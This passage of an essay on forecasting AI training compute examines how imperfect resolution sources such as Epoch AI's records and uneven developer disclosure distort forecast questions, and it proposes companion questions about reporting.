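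The last option is to ask about something outsiders can observe, such as the computing capacity of the largest site. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs ...*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could perform about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's, or roughly 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in total, in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. A question about whether any site could perform a run of 10^27 FLOP in three months would therefore have resolved "yes" by December 2025. Nine months later, Epoch AI knew of no actual run above half that size.

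Capacity questions are easier to settle because they don't require knowing which customers have the chips or what they do with them. Metaculus' *How large will the largest cluster used to train an AI model ...* is about size, but it still requires evidence that someone trained a model on the cluster. One part of it resolved at 50,900, when half of the forecasts lay between 23,700 and 33,600. A substitute measure can also be too loosely related to the subject. A review published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, doubted that forecasts about the Top500 were very informative about AI progress, because most of the supercomputers on that list run scientific simulations. A Manifold trader suggested counting the companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, since many publish accounts. That would be easy to check, but Anthropic spent many times that amount in the first half of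 2026 without revealing the cost of any single training run.

### Is an imperfect source good enough?

For scoring forecasters, a question writer would be largely right to prefer a clear source with known flaws to a truth nobody can establish. Two people who disagree about secret military projects can still agree on how RAND's question should resolve, and each can allow for gaps in Epoch AI's database. A question about what really happened would stay open for years or be settled by an administrator's guess.

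The objection is much weaker when other people use the result. In the first example, an official who took 57% as the probability that the run had happened would greatly underestimate it, and anyone who took the eventual "no" as evidence that it had not happened would be even further off. Asking many such questions does not average these errors out, because real runs stay secret much more often than false ones are reported by mistake. If developers disclose less each year, the rising number of "no" results could make it look as though training runs had stopped getting larger.

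Differences in disclosure can reverse comparisons between countries. DeepSeek published the figures needed to estimate V3's training computation, while the leading American developers have stopped publishing such figures for many models. Suppose an American run is 95% likely to happen and has a 60% chance of being credited if it does, while a Chinese run is 65% likely to happen and has a 90% chance of being credited. If a run that doesn't happen has a 2% chance of being credited by mistake, the probability of a "yes" is 57% for the American run and 59% for the Chinese one.

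A forecasting site can avoid much of this confusion without changing its resolution source. The question's title could ask whether a developer or Epoch AI will report a training run of 10^27 FLOP by a given date. A companion question could ask how likely Epoch AI is to publish an estimate for each leading developer's next model. This would spread a small pool of forecasters across more questions, and Metaculus's question on the most expensive run had attracted only 25 people. But readers could then see how much of a low probability came from doubt that the run would happen, rather than doubt that it would be recorded.
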